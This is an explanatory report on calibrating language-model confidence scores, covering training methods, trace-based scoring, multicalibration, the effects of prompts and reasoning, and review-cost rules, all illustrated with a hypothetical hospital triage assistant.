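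The researchers suggest that search results are noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. But they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the kind of question may explain some of the difference. *Look It Up* (2025) also found that web search made commercial models, including GPT-5, more accurate but made their stated confidence less well calibrated.

How well a confidence score works also depends on the type of case. One study scored each answer by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. The AUROC was 0.78 on licensing questions but 0.51 on specialist ones, and none of the corrections tried raised the specialist figure above 0.507. This is partly because the model answered few specialist questions correctly. Those questions had ten options, so about two thirds of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no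 score can predict.

Five larger and newer models answered 30.5% to 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly, yet the AUROC of their stated confidence was only 0.41 to 0.61, which lucky guesses can't fully explain. For one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, the AUROC was 0.87 on licensing questions and 0.61 on specialist ones. A hospital that tests a score mainly on routine patients may therefore learn little about how well it works for unusual ones.

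### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can take its reasoning path into account if it gives the score after reasoning. Before reasoning, it has only the question, so the score should estimate P(correct | question), the share of its possible attempts that would be correct. After reasoning, it can estimate P(correct | question, trace, answer), the probability that this particular answer is correct.

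Suppose a 61-year-old man with discomfort after dinner can safely wait, and the assistant correctly says so in seven of ten runs. A good confidence score given before reasoning would be 0.70 in all ten. After reasoning, the score should be lower in a run where the assistant misread his pulse than in one where it read his pulse correctly and considered a heart problem.

CALIBER, the training method by Finlay and colleagues, trains the model to give one confidence score before reasoning and another afterwards. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The target for the first score is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model earns a higher reward the closer each score is to its target, and a separate reward for correct answers.

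The score given before reasoning was hard to train alongside the other rewards. Its target is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it provided a weak training signal and the scores collapsed to a few values. The researchers solved this by training that score first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

The researchers compared CALIBER with simplified versions of methods that ask for only one score, training all of them on the same 30,000 mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, a 7-billion-parameter model's score after reasoning had an ECE of 0.028, 52.5% lower than the best competing method's 0.059. The model's accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% when it was trained for correctness alone. These figures may be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each trained model to report.

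With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, hardly better than the best competitor's 0.023. But CALIBER's AUROC was 0.80, and the competitor's was only 0.51.

The researchers also tested the models on three question sets unlike those in training: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia), and SimpleQA (obscure facts). For each set, the table compares CALIBER with the competing method that had the lowest ECE.

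| Questions | Model size | CALIBER's accuracy | CALIBER's ECE | Best competing ECE | CALIBER's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7 billion | 38% | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 63% | 0.082 | 0.121 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 5% | 0.296 | 0.464 | 0.67 |
| GPQA | 30 billion | 58% | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 57% | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 5% | 0.399 | 0.374 | 0.67 |

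CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons, but its scores were still far too high on SimpleQA. Matching each score to its own target seems to matter. Swapping the targets raised the ECE on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. But on the familiar mathematics problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets.

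Reasoning changed the scores only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its score by 5.0 points on average when its answer was correct and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Even a score given after reasoning is calibrated only on average over all the traces that end with that score. None of these tests was medical, so a hospital would still need to check whether labels from memory get scores that are too high.

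### Scoring the trace

Researchers can also score a trace without asking the model how confident it is. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models read the same trace and predict each next token, then counted the tokens on which the two predictions differed strongly. A trace starts with a score of 0.95 and loses 0.09 for each such token, down to a minimum of 0.05.

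Across eight open models and four sets of mathematics problems, this count had an average ECE of 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores based on token probabilities over the whole trace. The method also works when a supplier hides the token probabilities, because two other models can read the trace. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average ECE fell from 32.1–40.2% with stated confidence to 13.7–16.3%, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

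But the count was often worse at ranking answers. On one set of competition problems, the count's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for stated confidence. Combining the two worked better. The researchers raised the stated confidence to the power of the count plus four, so a stated 0.95 with three divergent tokens becomes 0.95⁷ = 0.70. On the same problems, this cut the ECE from 40.8% to 6.3% and kept the AUROC at 0.86. Part of the improvement is ordinary recalibration, because the formula lowers 0.95 to 0.81 even with no divergent tokens.

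Confidence also varies within a trace. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured how strongly a model favoured a few possible tokens at each point. They trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict from these measurements alone whether the final answer was correct. Measurements near the end of the trace were the most useful for this prediction.

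To test NeuralConf, the researchers ran a small model 128 times on each question and used the network's scores to weight the answers. Weighting raised accuracy over choosing the most common answer from 93.3% to 94.1% on school mathematics, from 94.7% to 94.9% on harder mathematics, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics exam questions. On a harder test with very plausible wrong options, NeuralConf ranked the small model's traces only slightly better than chance, but it ranked a larger model's traces much better. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked traces, not how well they were calibrated.

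Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, interrupted the model after each reasoning step and had it complete the answer five times. When these answers varied less after every step than after the one before, the final answer was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for other reasoning paths. A score based on token probabilities in the first step did not show this difference, because it was between 0.802 and 0.818 for all 300 problems.

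In larger tests, the traces that converged steadily led to the correct answer 93.2% of the time on school mathematics and 63.7% on harder problems, compared with 81.7% and 30.4% for the other traces. Steady convergence therefore helps to compare traces on similar problems, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being correct. All three methods were tested mainly on mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer, and they may work less well on triage notes.

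### Validating classes of paths

One objection to path-specific validation is that the assistant rarely writes the same trace twice, so no path has a track record. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can learn a separate probability for every prompt and answer because there are far too many combinations to observe.

The hospital can validate scores for classes of reasoning paths instead of finding a separate probability for every trace, just as doctors estimate a patient's risk from similar patients. Useful classes might be "matching guideline retrieved", "answered from memory" and "blood result unavailable". The hospital then gives a new label a probability equal to the accuracy of past labels with the same score and class.

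The hospital should define the classes before it looks at which labels were correct. If a property unrelated to accuracy splits the 400 cases into groups of 300 and 100, chance alone will produce an accuracy gap of more than seven points about once in 20 times. An analyst who tries 20 such properties should expect to find about one gap that large. The 28-point difference between guideline and memory is much too large to explain this way.

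The software must also be able to identify the class when it prints the score. "Retrieved a guideline dated within two years" would work, but "retrieved a correct guideline" wouldn't if nobody has checked the guideline. Classes based on the trace can be useful even if the trace doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer because, as Fedorova and colleagues point out, the property only has to be statistically related to the errors in the score.

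### Calibration within subgroups

A label can belong to several classes at once. For example, it might come from memory and concern a patient over 80. Multicalibration, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) traces to a paper from 2018, requires the scores to be calibrated within every class on a list, even if the classes overlap:

P(correct | score = s, class) = s

This must hold for every score and every listed class. Detommaso and colleagues describe a common algorithm that finds the combination of score and class that contributes most to the calibration error. It replaces the score for those cases with their observed accuracy, then repeats the search until the remaining errors are small. For the assistant, it would first lower the score from 0.88 to 0.67 for labels from memory, then raise the score to 0.95 for labels based on a guideline. The search has to be repeated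 because correcting one class can introduce errors in another that overlaps with it.

Multicalibration can improve discrimination, which recalibration based only on the score can't do. Correcting the assistant's top score separately for the two paths raises its AUROC over all 1,000 cases from 0.66 to 0.69, because the 100 labels from memory, which include 33 of the 48 errors, now have a lower score than the other 300. The Brier score falls from 0.171 to 0.165, a larger improvement than the original correction achieved.

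Fedorova and colleagues tested this approach on four sets of general questions. They defined classes by visible features of the trace, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these classes to topic classes reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four sets, trace classes alone worked better than topic classes alone.

### How many cases each class needs

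Each class needs enough past cases for a reliable estimate. The usual approximate margin of error, with 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. For the 100 labels from memory, the margin is about nine points, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from 58% to 76%. The hospital can be confident that 88% is too high, but it doesn't know whether the assistant is wrong for one in four of these patients or two in five.

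To estimate an accuracy of about 88% to within three points, the hospital needs about 450 cases, slightly more than the 400 it has. For an accuracy of about 67%, it needs about 940. Only one in ten of its past cases has both the top score and an answer from memory, so it would have to collect about 9,400 cases in total to get 940 of that kind.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* uses 100 simulated samples of 100 patients each to illustrate the problem. The calibration curves varied widely even though the underlying model was perfectly calibrated.

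The number of possible groups also grows quickly as properties are added, and five yes-or-no properties can divide the cases into 32 groups. If the 400 top-scored cases were spread evenly, each group would have only 12 or 13, and an accuracy of 88% in one group would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues warn that small groups can make multicalibration overfit, and they reduce the risk by combining cases over a range of scores.

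*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives theoretical estimates of how many more cases multicalibration needs. Reducing the average calibration error to ε requires a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/ε². For multicalibration, the number is roughly proportional to 1/ε³ if the number of classes can increase as the permitted error shrinks, so halving the error requires about eight times as many cases instead of four. With a short, fixed list of classes, the requirement still grows as 1/ε², although each added class can double the number of groups. A hospital with 1,000 cases should therefore choose two or three classes that it has good reason to expect will differ.

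### When average calibration is enough

Average calibration is enough if the hospital treats all labels with the same score alike and the mix of paths stays stable. If it accepts 400 labels scored 88%, it can expect 48 errors, however they are divided between the paths. It can use this to estimate the total number of errors or compare two suppliers on the same patients. If the nurse can't see which path the assistant took, 88% is also her best estimate, from the score alone, of the chance that a label is correct.

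Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic" to expect strong calibration, which means correct risks for every possible combination of patient characteristics, and they advise against making it the goal. Some of the same researchers had concluded in an earlier abstract, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, that strong calibration occurs only in utopia.

The average can be a better estimate of a class's accuracy than one based only on that class's cases. With 100 cases and an accuracy near 88%, the typical chance error is about three points. If the class's true accuracy differs from the average by less than that, the average will usually be closer to it. But the accuracy of labels from memory differs from the average by about 21 points, so even a rough estimate based on those labels alone will be much closer than 88%.

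Average calibration is not enough if the mix of paths changes or if it would be useful for staff to treat the paths differently, for example by checking more of the labels from memory. If the share of labels from memory rises from 25% to 40% and each path keeps its accuracy, the average accuracy will fall from 88% to about 84%. The hospital can monitor the mix without waiting for patients' outcomes, because the log records each path immediately.

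## What happens to confidence when the prompt, the reasoning or the case changes

A hospital may test its assistant carefully and still find later that the confidence scores no longer match real outcomes. The supplier may have reworded the instructions or let the model reason for longer, or a patient may resemble none of the 1,000 past cases. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time show how far each can move a score.

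### Changing only the prompt

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the text before an answer affects the answer's token probability. They tested five open models on four datasets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. None of the datasets is a medical benchmark. Each model wrote a short answer and stated its confidence, and the researchers marked the answer right or wrong. They then put the same answer after different prompts and measured its probability each time, keeping the stated confidence and the mark fixed.

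An answer often has several tokens, so the token score was the geometric mean of their probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60.

One prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". Another was the prompt that had produced the answer. It asked for the model's best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The table shows the averages over the 20 combinations.

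| Token score | Question only | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The mean score rose almost fivefold while the ECE stayed the same, because the errors changed direction. The mean score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The rise in AUROC shows that the ranking of the answers by score also changed, so stretching or shifting the scores could not turn one set into the other.

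Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of token probability in one context and lower in the other. In eight combinations, the better method changed between contexts by more than chance is likely to explain. Studies may therefore disagree about which method is better partly because they measured token probabilities after different prompts.

Asking for confidence was not the main cause. When the researchers added only an instruction to reply with a short guess, the AUROC of token probability was already 0.019 higher than that of stated confidence. Asking for both a guess and a probability increased that lead to 0.055. Part of the difference in level arises because a model gives a higher probability to an answer it wrote in response to the same prompt.

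The effect on ranking was much smaller when the models chose a letter from a list of options, a task closer to the invented assistant's choice between two labels. The AUROC then changed by only 0.043 on average, and never enough to change which method was better. But one model's ECE still changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. When a trivia answer had two accepted names, the standard name scored 11 points higher on average than the alternative, although both were correct. A correct answer scored only six points higher than another model's plausible wrong answer. A hospital that has one model rate another's labels could run into both problems. For example, "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" might get different scores.

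Kim and Kang conclude with a checklist for anyone who reports or compares confidence scores. A report should include:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the score and the right-or-wrong mark refer to the same answer
- the full text in front of the answer when the researchers read its probability
- the way they combined the token probabilities
- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the answer format
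- a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, beside the ECE
- the method and groups behind the ECE
- the uncertainty of any difference between two methods
- the source and exact wording of the answer, if the model rated one that somebody supplied

A correction fitted with one prompt also did not carry over to another. Suppose a hospital's staff recheck every label with a token score below 0.50. If a new instruction raised the scores as much as in this experiment, most labels could go unchecked even though none had changed. The hospital would have to rerun its past cases with the new instruction and fit the correction again. The shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but none of the models reasoned before answering, so the size of the shift in current reasoning models is unknown.

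### When longer reasoning raises confidence

Developers can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose it raises the invented assistant's accuracy from 76% to 80% and its average confidence score from 82% to 92%. The assistant's overconfidence, which is the gap between the two, then doubles from 6 to 12 percentage points.

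Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that reasoning can make a model overestimate experts' confidence more. They took 300 statements from reports by the United Nations' climate panel, whose scientists had labelled each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models guess them. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. On expert judgements of whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

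Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. These results are weak evidence of whether the model can judge its own answers, because its "confidence" was a guess at how sure the scientists were. A model could misjudge how sure they were and still report correctly that its guess had a 40% chance of being right.

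Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning and averaged the results. On the difficult science questions of GPQA, moving from the lowest to the highest level raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more. A likely reason is that a model can work out some science answers step by step but cannot reason its way to a fact it never learned. The same would apply to a fact the triage nurse did not write down.

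The researchers also measured the ECE on only the questions that a model got wrong at every level. It rose by seven points for o3-mini and two points for Claude from the lowest level to the highest. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so both models gave higher scores to their errors. This doesn't prove that the scores became less useful overall, because discrimination would have improved if the scores of correct answers rose even more.

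Newer models can also lose calibration while reasoning. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence scores models give before and after solving a problem. The later score was often better, but on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The two scores estimate different things, as *CALIBER* explains, so some change is normal. But the model has more information when it gives the later score, so that score should better separate right answers from wrong ones.

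### Does a model commit to its first idea?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of why reasoning might inflate confidence. It assumes that a model settles on a hypothesis at the start and that all the later text depends on it. If the trace for the 61-year-old man opens with indigestion, the next sentences will probably mention the meal and the normal pulse, because they fit. In this theory, the model then bases its confidence on how consistent the trace is, so each supporting sentence raises the score without making the hypothesis more likely to be right.

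In the theory's own experiment, Hiremath and Hiremath asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 25. These results contradict the assumption in its strict form, under which longer reasoning could never improve accuracy and overconfidence would grow with every added sentence.

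The experiment is weak evidence. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and a model may be more likely to leave out the required number when it is unsure. The reported ECE of 0.015 with the most reasoning is also wrong, because an ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which was 0.245.

A weaker version of the claim has better support. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that their stated confidence tracked how firmly they had settled on an answer more closely than whether it was right. Kim and Kang's result with supplied answers is consistent with this, since a model's own wrong answer got a slightly higher score than another model's wrong answer to the same question. But a model can settle on an answer late, after rejecting others, so neither result shows that its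 first idea decides the outcome.

### When reasoning improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the studies of longer reasoning. They compared six reasoning models with versions that had not learned to reason at length, on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count is probably unreliable, because the published results for two of the six models are identical to three decimals on every set, which suggests a copying error.

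Higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of a model called GLM was right 57% of the time and the ordinary version 64%, but the reasoning version had the lower ECE (0.209 versus 0.246).

To find out what in the trace made the difference, the researchers had another model delete parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces. The original model then answered again using the edited traces. The table shows the results for trivia questions.

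| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage on how confident to be | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and corrections | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Changing which parts of the trace remained hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect calibration. When the trace contained only the steps supporting the final answer, the ECE was about as bad as with no trace. The commitment theory may therefore describe one-sided reasoning fairly well, while reasoning that raises and rejects other answers can limit overconfidence. For the man with discomfort after dinner, a trace that includes a serious look at heart problems may give a better score than one that lists five reasons for indigestion.

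Extra text alone did not reliably improve calibration when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a trace to make the model continue.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, also found that long reasoning reduced overconfidence, this time on problems with many correct answers. Models had to list every timetable that met a set of rules, or every group of numbers that added up to a target. The researchers compared each model's stated confidence with the share of valid solutions it found. On the timetables, the ECE with short reasoning was above 0.78 for all three model families. With long reasoning, it fell below 0.10 for OpenAI's model but stayed above 0.56 for the open ones. Two of the three comparisons are between different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, so longer reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

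Listing possible diagnoses is a similar task, because a model may name two diseases and give high confidence that there are no others. But a high score for a complete list means something different from a high score for one triage label, and a model that scores one reliably could still score the other poorly.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that reason with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues let reasoning models reason for longer. A moderate amount of reasoning may help a model identify reasons for doubt, and further reasoning may mostly repeat the earlier steps.

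The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on the questions. Mei and colleagues found that calibration improved where reasoning raised accuracy and worsened where accuracy barely rose. Accuracy gains can't be the whole explanation, because calibration on the trivia questions in the table above improved with little gain in accuracy. But the models could answer most of those questions, while they often lacked the facts needed for SimpleQA. Reasoning at length about a missing fact can end in a plausible guess with a high confidence score.

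The studies also measured different quantities. Lacombe and colleagues measured a guess about experts' opinions, Guan and colleagues measured the completeness of a list, and the other studies measured the chance that an answer was right. In a fourth kind of task, numerical estimation, the model gives a range that should contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more reasoning generally improved such ranges in forecasts but did little for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) concludes that larger models do better and that extra reasoning doesn't always help.

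The hospital cannot predict from any of these results whether its own assistant's scores will rise or fall. If the supplier changes how much the assistant reasons, the old calibration results no longer apply, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

### Warnings about missing details, and questions without a right answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They first added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that there might not be enough information for a fully certain diagnosis. The confidence scores barely changed. GPT-5's average fell from 0.81 to 0.80, and the largest drop was GPT-4o-mini's, from 0.90 to 0.86.

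The researchers regard this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions still contained all their facts, and the models answered them about as accurately as before. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time without a warning and 84% with the strongest one, so cutting its confidence scores to 0.50 would have made its calibration much worse. A test of whether models notice missing facts would have to remove facts from the questions.

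In their other test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as wrong.

| Model | Average score, original questions | Average score, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with a score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% | 43% |
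| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave high confidence scores to fewer of its wrong answers. It answered 404 of the 500 questions wrongly, and 93 of those answers had a score above 0.8. GPT-4o gave 309 wrong answers, of which 214 had a score above 0.8. A hospital that compared the two models only on how often they declined to answer would therefore have preferred GPT-4o, which made more high-confidence errors. The two small open models gave almost every wrong answer a high score.

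The replacement option doesn't describe the situation well. A model that correctly works out the diagnosis has enough information, but its answer isn't on the list. "None of these" would have been fairer, and some of the models might have chosen it more often.

### Cases that look familiar but aren't

A patient can also resemble a common case except in the one respect that matters. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes 100 questions written to exploit this. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner and has signs that usually suggest bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. About half of the questions included an option to seek more information.

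Five physicians answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. The best models, none newer than January 2025, reached about 50%. The researchers measured confidence as the agreement among 15 runs, changing the patient's age by a few days each time so the runs would differ.

The runs agreed more often than they were right because DeepSeek-R1 tended to repeat its mistakes. Of 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the model answered nine correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs and eight incorrectly in at least 11. Its results were clearly mixed on only three. Repeating the question would therefore have warned staff about few of the errors.

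The researchers wrote these questions to make models fail, so the results don't measure how often such errors happen in practice. But they show that a score tested on typical cases may be far too high for a case with one unusual detail. Maximin Lange and colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a similar problem when they tested models on medical cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. They saw models make fluent recommendations for patients in circumstances for which no one had validated the model, with the same confidence score as for textbook cases. The article gives no figures, so it isn't clear how common this was.

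Lange's group has tried to make models ask for missing information. Its method raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The group has so far tested the method only on written cases. A question such as "Which tablets did he take?" may help a nurse more than a lower confidence score, because she then knows what to find out.

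### Confidence as the facts come in

In a real consultation the facts arrive gradually, and a good confidence score should start low and rise as they accumulate. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 ways of scoring confidence under these conditions, using 583 cases from three medical datasets, written as conversations or reports. The models saw between 1% and 100% of a case, in six steps, and had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 both became steadily more accurate as they saw more of the case.

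The researchers then calculated how closely the scores rose with accuracy over the six steps. For GPT-4.1, the correlation for stated confidence was at least 0.98 on all three datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations for the share of runs that gave the most common answer were 0.11, 0.36 and 0.83. These may be lower partly because repeated runs favour common diseases. If a patient has mentioned only a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time, although a cold or pneumonia would fit equally well.

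A high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are calibrated. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 70% in equal steps while the average score rises from 90% to 95% in equal steps. The correlation is perfect, but the first score is 70 points too high. Ren and colleagues did not report calibration error, so their results show which scores rise with accuracy but not which ones a nurse could read as the probability that an answer is correct.

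The best method for separating right diagnoses from wrong ones also depended on the dataset. Stated confidence worked best on the two conversation datasets, and agreement between runs worked best on the cases adapted from licensing examinations. One token-based score for Llama-3.1 had an AUROC of 0.77 on the examination cases and 0.50 on one set of conversations.

Ren and colleagues argue that a medical confidence score should reflect whether there is enough information as well as whether the diagnosis is right. After the model proposes a diagnosis, their method, MedConf, searches medical texts for that condition's usual symptoms. The model marks each symptom as supported by the patient's account, missing from it or contradicted by it, and then gives a score. In their example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a diagnosis of appendicitis with a score of only 30,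 because several decisive signs are missing.

On one dataset, MedConf's AUROC with Llama-3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes some very poor methods, so MedConf's advantage over the best of the 27 was smaller. Staff can also check its list of missing symptoms. The researchers also report that MedConf improved accuracy and efficiency in medical agents, which are systems that choose what to ask next.

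### Search results and tools

Retrieval can also change the answer itself, which makes its effect on confidence harder to isolate. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45% to 88%, a far larger gain than any amount of reasoning produced. It also overestimated the scientists' confidence less. But the statements came word for word from published reports that print the label after each sentence, so the model may simply have found the answers, which a triage assistant could not do.

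There is less clinical evidence. MedConf uses retrieval to check a diagnosis, and the CliniCARE-Bench systems searched patient records, but neither experiment kept the patient the same and changed only the documents or tool results. The invented hospital could test this by running 100 past cases three times, once with the current guideline, once with an outdated one and once with none. If the outdated guideline produced more wrong labels but the same scores, staff would know that they can't rely on the score to catch errors caused by outdated documents.

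### Reading the trace

The model computes every token, including the label, from the whole prompt as well as from the reasoning trace. A detail in the prompt can therefore influence the label directly, without appearing in the trace. A nurse who reads the trace to judge the score could miss that influence, because the trace appears to show how the assistant reached its label but is not a record of the model's calculations.

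Suppose a note from the man's family doctor reads "probably his stomach again". The assistant might give that remark a lot of weight and still write a trace that mentions only the meal, the pulse and the blood pressure. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and the nurse could not know that the label depended on the remark. In Kim and Kang's experiment, an instruction to reply briefly changed which answers got high probabilities, which shows that even text with no information about the question can have a large effect.

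Yoon and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning trace and found that the trace does influence the confidence score. Removing phrases such as "maybe" more than doubled the ECE while accuracy stayed the same. Removing the passage in which the model discusses its own confidence changed calibration little, even though that passage looks like the justification for the score. A nurse who studied that passage and skipped the hedging phrases as filler would miss the part that affected calibration more. Individual scores may have changed more than these averages suggest.

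Having a model read the trace gives mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it for a new score, sometimes telling it to look for flaws. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially with that instruction. It worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the share of scores between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

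Reading a trace can still expose a specific mistake. One of the questions about unusual cases involved a patient whose lost limbs ruled out the standard places to measure blood pressure. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that staff could measure it on the forehead, which is impossible. A nurse who saw that sentence would rightly reject the answer. But if she found no such mistake, she still wouldn't know whether the label depended on something the trace left out, or whether labels with the same score are right 95% of the time or 70%.

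## Using the score to decide which triage cases a clinician reviews

Staff can save time by using a good confidence score to decide which triage labels to accept without a check. For every "can wait" label, the hospital has to weigh the staff time a review would take against the risk of leaving someone with an emergency in the waiting room.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a "can wait" label is correct, M the cost of a missed emergency and R the cost of a review. Accepting the label costs nothing if it is correct and M if it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − p) × M. A review costs R in either case, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. The hospital should therefore accept the label without review only if:

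(1 − p) × M < R

A triage label can stand without review if p, the probability that it is correct, exceeds 1 − R ÷ M, where R is the weight given to one clinician review and M is the weight given to a missed emergency. If a missed emergency counts as much as ten reviews, p must exceed 1 − 1 ÷ 10 = 0.90. Any label with a lower probability goes to a clinician, a step researchers call deferral.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's 400 top-scored labels were all "can wait", so the 48 errors among them were all missed emergencies. In the table, each missed emergency counts as ten reviews.

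| Probability the hospital uses | Accepted | Reviewed | Missed emergencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score: 0.95 | 400 | 0 | 48 | 480 |
| Corrected score: 0.88 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| By path: 0.95 with a guideline, 0.67 from memory | 300 | 100 | 15 | 250 |

Staff who trust the model's stated confidence of 0.95 expect 20 of the 400 labels to be wrong. At 10 units per miss, skipping review would cost 200 units, half the cost of reviewing every case. The corrected confidence is 0.88, so 48 labels are wrong and skipping review actually costs 480 units. Because 0.88 is slightly below the 0.90 threshold for skipping review, clinicians review all 400 cases, and 352 of those reviews only confirm a correct label.

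Scoring labels from memory separately from those based on a guideline cuts the cost to 250. Reviewing the 100 labels from memory uncovers 33 errors, about one for every three reviews. Staff would need to review 20 guideline-based labels to find one error, which would cost more than missing it. The corrected score of 0.88 was already calibrated for these 400 cases as a group, so the saving comes from better discrimination between correct and incorrect labels.

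### Changing the assumptions

The best policy depends heavily on how many reviews a missed emergency is worth.

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Accept all 400 | Review only labels from memory | Review all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 130 | 400 |
| 5 | 240 | 175 | 400 |
| 10 | 480 | 250 | 400 |
| 20 | 960 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 850 | 400 |

Reviewing only the labels from memory works best when a miss is given the same weight as about three to 20 reviews. Above 20, reviewing everyone is better. A weight of ten is probably too low for a missed heart attack. At a weight of 100, a case can skip review only if p exceeds 0.99, and none of the assistant's groups comes close to that accuracy.

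The hospital could set different ratios for different patients, such as five for a sore ankle and 100 for upper abdominal discomfort in people over 50. A clinician would then review the 61-year-old man's case even if his label had a well-tested score of 0.95.

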